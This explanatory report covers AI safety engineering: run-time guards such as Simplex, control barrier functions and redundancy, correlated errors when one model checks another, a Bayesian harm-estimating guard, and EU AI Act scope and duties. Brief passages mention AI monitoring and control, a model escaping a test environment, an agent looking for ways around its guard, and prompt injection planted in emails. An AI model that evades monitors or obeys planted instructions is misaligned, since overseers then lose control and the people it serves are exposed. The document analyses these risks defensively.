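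However, techniques respond differently to the unexpected. A rule-based planner can stop when no rule applies, whereas a neural network may label a forklift mast a pallet with high confidence. Driving in open surroundings also depends heavily on learned perception, so in practice the risks from the technique and from the surroundings often occur together. Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI, including whether the training data covers the surroundings and how well the trained model performs.

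They reply, in effect, that the two kinds of analysis should be done in sequence. Engineers cannot judge whether a dataset covers the surroundings until they have described those surroundings and decided how the vehicle should behave in them. This is convincing, but the second step is still weak. Nolte and colleagues call for more research on how to derive performance targets for AI components from safety targets for the whole vehicle. Without such a method, a team may know the acceptable collision rate and the detector's accuracy but not whether the detector is good enough.

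### Techniques change faster than their controls

If safety researchers begin to study a technique only after it has become popular, engineers will use it for years without suitable controls. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for such a delay in AI Topics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They gathered about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research papers and most of the rest were media articles. They narrowed the research papers to about 1,500 by searching for more than 100 safety-related terms. They compared the popularity of each technique and artefact in these papers with its popularity in AI research as a whole.

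| Subject | Peak in all AI research | Peak in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | mid-1980s | early 1990s |
| Extractors, which include expert systems | late 1980s | early 1990s |
| Planning and scheduling | late 1990s | a few years later |
| Agents | late 1990s | early 2000s |

They estimated the delay at about five years. They also found that safety research concentrated on certain combinations of AI technique and safety problem. For example, papers on adversarial attacks were associated only with neural networks, and relatively few papers connected Bayesian or evolutionary methods with any safety problem.

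The direction of the delay is plausible, but its length is uncertain. The 1,500 papers span 48 years, an average of about 31 a year, and the researchers divided them among 14 techniques. They also smoothed the yearly figures, which makes it harder to date a peak. Even a reliable estimate would measure when researchers began writing about a technique's safety, which could be long before or after anyone had a working control.

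The keyword count also could not distinguish papers that solved a safety problem from papers that only mentioned one, because the program looked for terms in titles, abstracts and metadata. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grouped "belief revision", a standard topic in knowledge representation, with changes in a learned model's input data, so papers about updating a set of logical statements could count as safety research. Their research sources also included magazines such as *New Scientist*.

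The apparent lack of work on Bayesian methods is probably the least reliable finding. Aerospace engineers have studied the failures of Kalman filters for decades, and satellite navigation has a method for bounding position errors. An article about that method can deal entirely with the safety of a Bayesian estimator but not appear in an AI archive or use the expected terms. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their results for reinforcement learning, because their search found almost no link between it and safe exploration.

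Problems with individual controls are better evidence for the argument. For example, the detectors did badly after a change in the training recipe, and the verification tool struggled with small transformers. Neural networks have dominated AI for over a decade, yet a control made for one kind of network may not suit the next. The yard vehicle's scanner would need no changes if the training recipe changed or the vehicle used a transformer.

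System-level measures can become outdated too. The swap test assumes that the new component does the same job as the old one, but people often adopt a new technique because it can do more. Suppose the freight yard's office replaces an online booking form with an agent that reads emails and sends gate codes. The old access rules allowed the form to write to the booking calendar, and they were not designed for a program that outsiders could influence by email.

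This weakens the argument but does not refute it. Engineers can usually tell when such a review is due, because the component has received new inputs, tools or permissions. A technique-specific control, by contrast, may need rechecking even after a routine retraining that changed none of these.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Two teams of safety engineers have used arguments like these to propose a change of priorities. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), which covers physical systems such as vehicles and chemical plants, distinguishes between making an AI component safe and using it safely. Making the component itself safe may require engineers to exclude the most capable techniques, restrict what the component can learn, or discard any output that a simpler program rejects. Discarding those outputs means the component can never be more capable than the program that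 checks it.

They would rather have a separate safety function deal with the hazard. A mistake by the AI then triggers a stop, which wastes time but does not hurt anyone. This turns a safety problem into a reliability problem, for which engineers need much less evidence.

Their first scenario is a plant that already has a conventional controller and an independent safety function. Engineers add an AI controller and a monitor that returns control to the old controller when the AI performs badly. The monitor is there to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. For safety, the engineers only have to show that the new parts can't interfere with the safety function. The AI could even keep learning during operation, since the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI behaves.

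In the second scenario, the old controller was responsible for safety and there is no independent function. Engineers then have to establish three claims:

1. The monitor detects a dangerous trend and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from that point.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old controller from doing so.

Whether switching controllers works depends on how fast the system changes. A large tank that takes ten minutes to overheat leaves plenty of time to switch. If somebody steps out 5 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s, the vehicle would reach them in one second.

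Winther and Fredriksen's case is strong for machines that can stop safely and for upgrades to plants with a proven controller. It is weaker for cars, their main example. They suggest using a cable under the road to keep a car in its lane, and radar or lidar with simple rules to avoid collisions. The cable would require rebuilding the roads. As for the rules, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one kind of accident, and cite a study of human drivers' accidents that used 37 categories. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option for autonomous driving, and that engineers are "stuck" if such AI has to perform a safety function without enough evidence.

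Bloomfield and Rushby go further in their 2025 position paper, concluding that "we should stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". Aligning a model means training it to act on the intentions and values that people want it to have. They consider alignment intractable for opaque models, because training cannot remove huge numbers of individually rare defects. Safeguards inside a model also rely on its representation of the situation, so an error there can make both the model and the safeguards fail. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to require outside monitoring, varied components and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses. They also want developers to provide interfaces that let customers add their own checks.

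The slogan is more extreme than their own analysis. The same paper calls improving models through internal tuning welcome and necessary, but insufficient. In the longer report, they place approaches on a spectrum from trusting the AI completely to not trusting it at all, and accept that systems that rely on AI for perception need some of both.

Bloomfield and Rushby's position is most convincing where engineers can list the hazards and specify an outside check, as with the yard vehicle or an office agent that must not send gate codes to strangers. It is least convincing for general-purpose models because, as they acknowledge, correctness is hard to specify for many of these models' tasks and the checks will often need AI as well. If a second language model reviews the first one's legal advice, the second model's training matters for the same reasons as the first's. Giving up on alignment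 would therefore weaken some of the outside checks they recommend.

They also call the threats from artificial general intelligence (AGI) "remote". AGI would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, and they think current technology is a long way from real intelligence. In the longer report, they side with those who believe large language models are already approaching the limits of scaling, and they argue that such models cannot reason over a model of the world.

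AI's progress since then counts against this view. An AI coding agent took two months to write the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition. Claude models have also broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both tasks take many steps, and a model would be unlikely to complete them if it could not reason about the system it was working on. Neither achievement amounts to AGI, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but it is no longer reasonable to plan as if it were far off.

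Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to give long-term threats less attention is therefore much less well supported. Their case for outside checks does not depend on when AGI arrives, and by their own reasoning it becomes more urgent. They suggest that existential risks might require failure rates as low as one in a trillion, which nobody could establish by testing a model. But more capable models also make outside checks harder to build. The yard vehicle's scanner has never had to contain a component that could look for a way around it, but OpenAI's models have already broken out of an isolated test environment.

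## Run-time guards: how they work and when they fail

A run-time guard checks an AI component or its effects during operation, and blocks, limits or replaces outputs that could cause harm. The yard vehicle's laser scanner and brakes are a simple example. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) prefers an architecture that can tolerate a failure safely over one that depends only on improving the AI. Clause 10.2 describes three arrangements, which engineers can combine: switching to a backup, keeping the AI's output within limits, and running several redundant components.

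### Switching to a backup

The classic switching design is Simplex. As *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains, it has a complex controller that performs well but may be impossible to verify, and a safety controller that performs less well but is simple enough to test exhaustively. Both compute commands all the time. A decision module uses the complex controller's commands while the system stays within a safety envelope, and otherwise switches to the safety controller.

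On the yard vehicle, the complex controller would be the planner, and the safety controller might do nothing except brake in a straight line. Ten times a second, the decision module would:

1. read the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle
2. predict both for a tenth of a second later if the vehicle follows the planner's command
3. calculate whether full braking from that point would stop the vehicle in time
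4. pass on the planner's command if it would, and brake at once if it would not

At 5 m/s, the vehicle needs 4.17 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s² without delay, and it travels 0.5 m in a tenth of a second. The decision module therefore takes over at 4.67 m, regardless of why the planner made a mistake.

Versions of this design have several names. Winther and Fredriksen use "safety bag" for any architecture that can prevent an AI failure from putting the system in a hazardous state. The standards body ASTM published a framework for "run-time assurance" in 2021, as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, emphasise that the guard does not depend on the structure of the controller it protects, so it passes the swap test. They also warn that some confidence in the controller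 is still needed.

A guard can monitor the AI's outputs or the state of the whole system. Winther and Fredriksen point out that monitoring the state gives the AI more freedom, because the guard intervenes at the last possible moment, but this works only if the state changes slowly enough for the guard to act. TR 5469 also covers monitoring the inputs. Simple limits on input values are of little use, since every pixel in a picture of an unfamiliar object can have an ordinary brightness.

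In the original Simplex design, the safety controller stays in control permanently after a switch, so the yard vehicle would stand still for the rest of the day after its first close encounter. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to a neural controller and retrain it during operation. Engineers should require a wider margin for returning control than for taking it, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second.

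Simplex also normally requires advance proof that the safety controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. On the yard vehicle, for example, the guard could store a braking plan it has already checked, and accept a new command only after checking a plan that would follow it. If the backup controller proposed a bad plan, the vehicle would carry out the stored one. In one of the paper's case studies, simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

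### Limiting the output

A supervisor leaves the AI in control but keeps its output within a permitted range. For example, it could cap the vehicle's speed at 4.18 m/s along the row of docks, whatever speed the planner outputs. The shields used in reinforcement learning apply the same idea to individual actions. ISO and IEC warn that if the limits are too tight, the AI will just imitate the limiter and there will be no reason to use the AI.

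Fixed limits on commands work poorly for machines with momentum, because a vehicle told to go at zero speed does not stop at once. A control barrier function takes this into account. Engineers choose a function h that is positive or zero when the system can still stay safe, and the guard permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. If h starts at or above zero, the condition keeps h(t) at or above h(0)e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative.

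For a vehicle approaching a stationary person, let d be the distance, v the speed, a the acceleration and b the strongest braking available. The safety margin is the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2b)

The distance shrinks at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Substituting this into the condition gives

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With v = 5 m/s, b = 3 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

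| Distance (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3.8 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| 4.17 | 0 | −3.0 |

At a distance of 6 m, the guard raises the planner's braking command to 1.9 m/s² if it is 1 m/s², but leaves it unchanged if it is 2.5 m/s². This is gentler than the switching design, which does nothing until the distance falls to 4.67 m and then brakes fully.

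If someone steps out 1 m ahead, h is already negative, and the formula requires braking at 4.9 m/s², which the vehicle cannot do. ISO and IEC note that barrier functions do not actively steer a system back to safety, and suggest using them to trigger a conventional backup controller.

The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the model. On wet ground, with braking at 2 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the vehicle needs 8.75 m to stop from 5 m/s, but the formula above gives only 4.17 m. Engineers can build the pessimistic figures into h, but the vehicle will then slow down earlier every time. The guard also needs a correct distance. If it took d from the badly tuned Kalman filter, which placed a walking person 4.8 m too far away, it could permit a collision even though its condition was satisfied.

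### Redundant channels

Redundant components can protect a system even if none of them is a dedicated backup. The yard vehicle could stop whenever either the camera network or a separate radar system detected a person. It would then fail dangerously only if both missed the person, but a false alarm from either would stop it. A machine that cannot stop safely may need three channels, with a majority vote deciding what it does.

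Different kinds of redundancy catch different faults. Repeating a calculation three times can catch a brief hardware fault, but a network with bad weights will make the same mistake each time. Comparing a measurement with a physical model can reveal a broken sensor, for instance when the measured distance to a wall stays constant while the wheels are turning. Neither method helps if a network has never learned to recognise a person carrying a ladder.

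For such faults, ISO and IEC recommend diversity, including different AI techniques and different formulations of the problem. There is no single accepted measure of diversity. ISO and IEC also suggest using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but a simulation can reveal only failures whose causes it includes.

### An F-16 rescue

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a switching guard saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at more than 400 knots and nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover.

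At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over because it had detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have covered in little more than three seconds at the average speed of the dive.

The system had entered service less than two years earlier. The unverified controller here was a person, but the guard would work the same way with an AI pilot, because it acts on the aircraft's path towards the ground. A single rescue can't show how often the system fails to act or interrupts a safe manoeuvre.

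### Four conditions for success

For a guard like this to prevent harm, four conditions have to hold:

- The guard can observe the hazard.
- It detects the hazard early enough.
- The system can reach a safe state from there.
- The guard is independent, so that whatever makes the AI component fail does not disable the guard too.

Observation fails when the guard's sensor can't distinguish danger from normal work. To pick up a trailer, the yard vehicle has to reverse until the two touch. A distance sensor that stopped the vehicle for anything nearby would make this impossible, so the guard has to tell a trailer from a person standing in front of it. That probably requires a second learned detector.

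A guard built with AI is harder to justify than a simple one. A guard needs stronger evidence than the component it checks, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends avoiding machine learning in guards where possible. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, also doubt that anyone can argue a learned model is fault-free, because its failures are too easy to find. The yard's operator might do better to keep people out of the coupling area.

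Detection can come too late even if the sensor works perfectly. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. A guard that only checks for contact would find no problem, but the car will hit the wall in 14 milliseconds. They therefore distinguish states that break no rule now from states in which the system can also avoid breaking one later. A guard has to act while the system can still avoid breaking a rule.

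An aircraft may have no safe state within reach, however early the guard detects a failure. If an AI pilot fails over an ocean, two hours from the nearest runway, the guard's backup has to fly for two hours and then land. That is much of the AI pilot's job, so the backup can't be as simple as a brake. The F-16's automatic recovery solved an easier problem, since it only had to keep the aircraft in the air until the pilot could take over again.

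A guard is not independent of the component it checks if both rely on the same data or are vulnerable to the same conditions. On the Hitomi satellite, the software calculated the sun's direction from the same faulty estimate it was supposed to check. The yard vehicle's scanner shares no sensor or software with the network, but fog or dust can impair both.

### The yard vehicle in fog

Suppose the yard vehicle has one critical encounter an hour, in which it will hit someone unless either the detector or the scanner works. One encounter in 100 happens in fog. The figures below are hypothetical.

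| | Fog | Clear air | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Detector misses the person | 5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Scanner then misses too | 30% | 0.1% | – |
| Both fail, per million hours | 150 | 0.5 | about 150 |

An engineer who knew only the average miss rates would use 0.1% for the detector and 0.4% for the scanner. The scanner's figure assumes that its miss rate in each kind of weather is the same for all encounters. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 4 failures per million hours, or one in about 29 years of continuous operation. The true figure is about 150 per million hours, or one every nine months. The estimate is too low because both devices do badly at the same time, which the averages don't show.

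Almost all the risk comes from the 1% of encounters that happen in fog. Halving both miss rates in clear air would prevent fewer than 0.4 failures per million hours, so any redesign has to start with fog.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. In 10,000 encounters in clear air, the expected number of double failures is 0.005. In 10,000 encounters with the normal share of fog, it is 1.5, and there is still a 22% chance of seeing none. But 1,000 encounters in fog would produce about 15. ISO and IEC similarly recommend including rare events with serious consequences in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency.

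### AI checking AI

Many developers use one language model to check another, and the same problem arises if both tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the probability that both are wrong from their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

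In one study, 15 open-weight models judged true and false claims. When the models answered in text, both models in an average pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The figure fell to 9.1% with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a claim is true. The probes made fewer errors, but their errors were just as correlated across models.

Developers often choose a checker from a different company or model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. In one set of tests with probes, this reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

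That conclusion may not apply to systems with very low error rates. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.26, both will accept the same false claim about 8% of the time, and roughly half of these double failures would occur even if their errors were independent. If each model accepts 0.1% of false claims, both would accept the same one about once in a million if their errors were independent, but about 260 times in a million with the same correlation. For the yard vehicle, the correlation is 0.07, yet it accounts for 97% of the double failures.

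Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so the check misses the errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models make similar mistakes, in a study of more than 350 models called *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even if they came from different companies. They may still share fewer mistakes in total, because each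 makes fewer. When one model graded others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always pick the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

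Engineers also can't work out from pairwise correlations how often a whole group of models will fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and some of these may have had faulty answer keys. But no vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong.

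A second model is therefore most useful when it checks independent evidence, such as the booking system's records in the case of the freight yard's office agent. Developers should also test both models on cases with known answers, especially difficult ones, and measure how often both are wrong on the same case. These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how well a checker would do against a model that was trying to deceive it.

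### A Bayesian guard

Yoshua Bengio and several groups of co-authors have proposed a guard that estimates the probability of harm before an agent acts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the guard uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm, and the guard uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each theory as data arrive.

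The guard could simply average the predictions, but the true theory may be in the minority. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic prediction among the plausible theories. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If H is harm, x the proposed action and its context, and τ* the true theory, then

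P(H | x, τ*) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ) among the theories kept

This holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

Suppose the office agent is about to send a driver the gate code, and the guard blocks any action with more than a 10% risk of harm.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Risk of harm if it is true |
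|---|---|---|
| The request is genuine | 90% | 0.1% |
| Several people share the driver's account | 8% | 5% |
| Somebody has stolen the account | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.7%. With α = 0.05, the guard keeps the first two theories, calculates a risk of 5% and allows the message. With α = 0.01, it also keeps the theft theory, so it calculates a risk of 60% and blocks the message. If the true theory had a prior probability of 10%, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.005, and the guard would block the message.

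A detailed theory of the real world could have a far smaller prior probability. If that probability were one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and the guard would keep many improbable but alarming theories. The guarantee would still hold, but the agent might be unable to do anything useful.

The experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this trade-off on a small scale. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options to earn rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run. One of 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards was true. When α was near zero, the guard prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, but when α was near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it performed about as well as a guard that used the average risk. A 95% guarantee would have required α below 0.00005,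 where the guard was extremely cautious.

The guarantee also needs several assumptions:

- The true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero.
- The guard can calculate the probabilities of the theories accurately enough.
- It can find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly, before each action.
- Its data and its definition of harm allow it to recognise harm.

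If the first assumption fails, the guard can assign high probability to a wrong theory, as the Bayesian estimator did when the camera mount slipped. The last assumption is difficult to meet because "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks for the calculations and ask how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in the networks' estimates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the proposal, asks more generally whether anyone can enforce these conditions without assuming the safety they are meant to guarantee.

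Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the risk that the guard itself might develop goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose training a model to estimate probabilities without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the model learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. They prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and the training does not make them much more common.

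Bengio's organisation LawZero promotes the design as a guard for the most advanced AI systems. But according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the predictor. A predictor without goals could still make the same factual errors as the agent it checks, particularly if both learned from the same sources. The paper also specifies what labelling the training data must achieve but gives no finished method for labelling it.

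The proposed guard estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. This assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. For an aircraft in a dive, doing nothing is the most dangerous option, so the guard would also need a recovery manoeuvre.

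## How standards and laws use the two approaches

Engineers who sell machines or software can't choose freely between guards and technique-specific controls, because laws and standards already require some of each. The AI technique used can determine whether a rule applies, as when a law covers machine learning but not ordinary software. It can also determine what the rule requires, as when developers have to check training data only if they trained a model. These two effects are separate. For example, one EU rule discussed below applies because a machine uses machine learning, but it requires a limit on where the machine may go.

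### What counts as AI

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI by technique. Software counted if its developers had used an approach listed in Annex I and it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning and reinforcement learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
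- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The yard vehicle's Kalman filter was plainly on that list, as was every navigation filter that engineers had built since the 1960s.

The final Act of 2024 has no such list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Nolte and colleagues call this definition extremely broad and partly blurry, because any sufficiently complex set of rules could count as inferring decisions. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but recital 12, which explains it, excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the two families of technique that make inference possible, and omits the statistical group from the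 earlier list. Techniques therefore still matter, but now they help to interpret the word "infers".

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple predictions such as an average of past values, and some well-established optimisation methods. Long-established use is one sign that a method does not go beyond basic data processing.

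A Kalman filter is probably outside this definition, though it is a hard case. It infers where a person is, and its predictions influence how the vehicle moves. But engineers wrote its equations and settings, it does not learn how to compute its estimates, and the method is more than 60 years old.

The planner's rules also fall outside the definition if the program only checks them in a fixed order. Engineers could instead store the same rules in a knowledge base and add an inference engine, a program that chains rules together to reach conclusions. This version could fall within the definition even if it drove the vehicle in the same way, because the guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI.

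ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, has a narrower definition, which Nolte and colleagues prefer. It defines an AI model as one that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This clearly includes a trained network and excludes a fixed set of rules, but the filter is a less clear case. If engineers estimate the measurement noise from recordings, one of the filter's settings comes from data, and a literal reader could call the whole filter AI.

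The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 has the broadest definition of an AI model, which can be any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process. Its examples include linear functions and dynamic Bayesian networks. The Kalman filter is one such network.

| Document | Neural network | Kalman filter | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2021 proposal | AI | AI | AI if they form an expert system |
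| AI Act, final text with guidelines | AI | probably not AI | not AI, unless an inference engine combines them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI | unclear if data determined its settings | not AI |
| TR 5469 | AI | AI | AI |

These differences may not matter much for the yard vehicle under EU law. The Act defines AI systems, not components, so an assessor would probably treat the network, filter and planner as one system. But a vehicle that located people with radio tags and a Kalman filter might have no AI under the Act's definition, even if a badly tuned filter made it dangerous. General machinery law would still apply to it.

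In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that laws should not use the term "AI" to define their scope. He says a legal definition should cover what the law is meant to cover and little else, and that people should be able to understand and apply it. In his view, no existing definition of AI meets these requirements. He proposes that lawmakers instead decide which risk concerns them and name its source, which may be a technique (such as reinforcement learning), a use (such as facial recognition) or a capability (such as physically interacting with the surroundings).

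The Kalman filter supports his argument because its legal status doesn't depend on how dangerous it is. But naming techniques also has a drawback, since lawmakers would have to revise the list as new techniques spread. The AI Act already follows part of his advice, because it starts with a general definition of AI but bases its heavier duties on uses and capabilities.

### Duties for models and duties for systems

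European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models separately in the article on scope.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. Under the EU AI Act, its developer has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. If the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", the developer also has to test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties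 don't depend on what a particular customer does with the model.

The duties for systems depend mainly on use. A system is high-risk if it has one of the listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The freight yard's office agent books docks and sends gate codes. Neither use is listed, so the company that built the agent has few duties under the Act, while the developer of the underlying model keeps the same duties. This division fits the argument that someone must be responsible for a model whose uses nobody can list in advance. But it leaves the office exposed to attack, because the Act does not require the agent's builder to separate instructions from data, and documenting the model does not stop an instruction planted in an email.

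For high-risk systems, the law connects the two sets of duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act in July 2026. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must now agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

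One ban in the same regulation leaves developers to decide how to combine the two approaches. It prohibits AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and, outside the model, filtering outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. The provider must show that the combination it chooses works.

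### How technique affects high-risk duties

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are the same for every technique. Providers have to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The main exception is the data requirements in the amended Article 10. Developers who train a model have to meet quality criteria for their training, validation and test data, while those who do not train one have to meet the criteria only for test data. Replacing a hand-written expert system with a decision tree learned from examples would therefore add duties, even if both did the same job.

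The technique a system uses also affects who may assess it. Some products need approval from an independent assessor, called a notified body. The regulation introduces codes that specify which systems each body is competent to assess, and one group of codes refers to the underlying technology. This reflects a central argument for technique-specific controls, that an assessor needs to know how a component works to judge whether its controls are adequate.

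Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider determines the purpose. AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The yard vehicle's network is outside the safety function in functional safety terms, but it is probably a safety component in law, because one purpose of detecting people is to avoid hitting them. Even if a supplier described it as a tool for smoother traffic, the definition's clause about dangerous failures could still apply. The definition does not specify whether an assessor should assume the scanner is working when judging such a failure. If the scanner counts, a good safeguard could take the AI out of the high-risk category, which would give manufacturers a reason to build one.

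The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the supporting standards were late.

### The TR 5469 grid

TR 5469 combines technique and role in a single table. One axis is the technology class:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
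- Class III: existing standards do not work, and no known methods fill the gap.

The other axis is the usage level, from A1 to D.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | existing standards | additional requirements | no known route |
| A2 | part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions, as in diagnostics | existing standards | additional requirements | no known route |
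| B1 | used only to develop a safety-related system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | existing standards | additional requirements | no known route |
| B2 | used only during development, and the function cannot decide automatically | existing standards | additional requirements | no known route |
| C | outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | existing standards | additional requirements | no known route |
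| D | cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated it and controlled its behaviour | existing standards | existing standards | existing standards |

The AI may continue learning during operation only at level D. At every other level, its learning has to end during development.

Class depends on more than the technique. ISO and IEC expect most deep learning models to be in class II or III, but the software libraries that run them can be in class I. Engineers can check a small network against ten written rules about aircraft positions, so placing it in class II is easier to justify than doing so for a large network that has to "detect all pedestrians". A model can also be in class I if people set its parameters by hand, or analysed and verified the parameters it learned.

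The four parts of the yard vehicle fit the grid as follows:

| Part | Technology class | Usage level |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | II if engineers can find sufficient additional methods, otherwise III | C, or arguably A1 |
| Kalman filter | I, if engineers can verify its model and settings | the same as the network |
| Planner | I | the same as the network |
| Laser scanner | not AI, so ordinary standards apply | performs the safety function |

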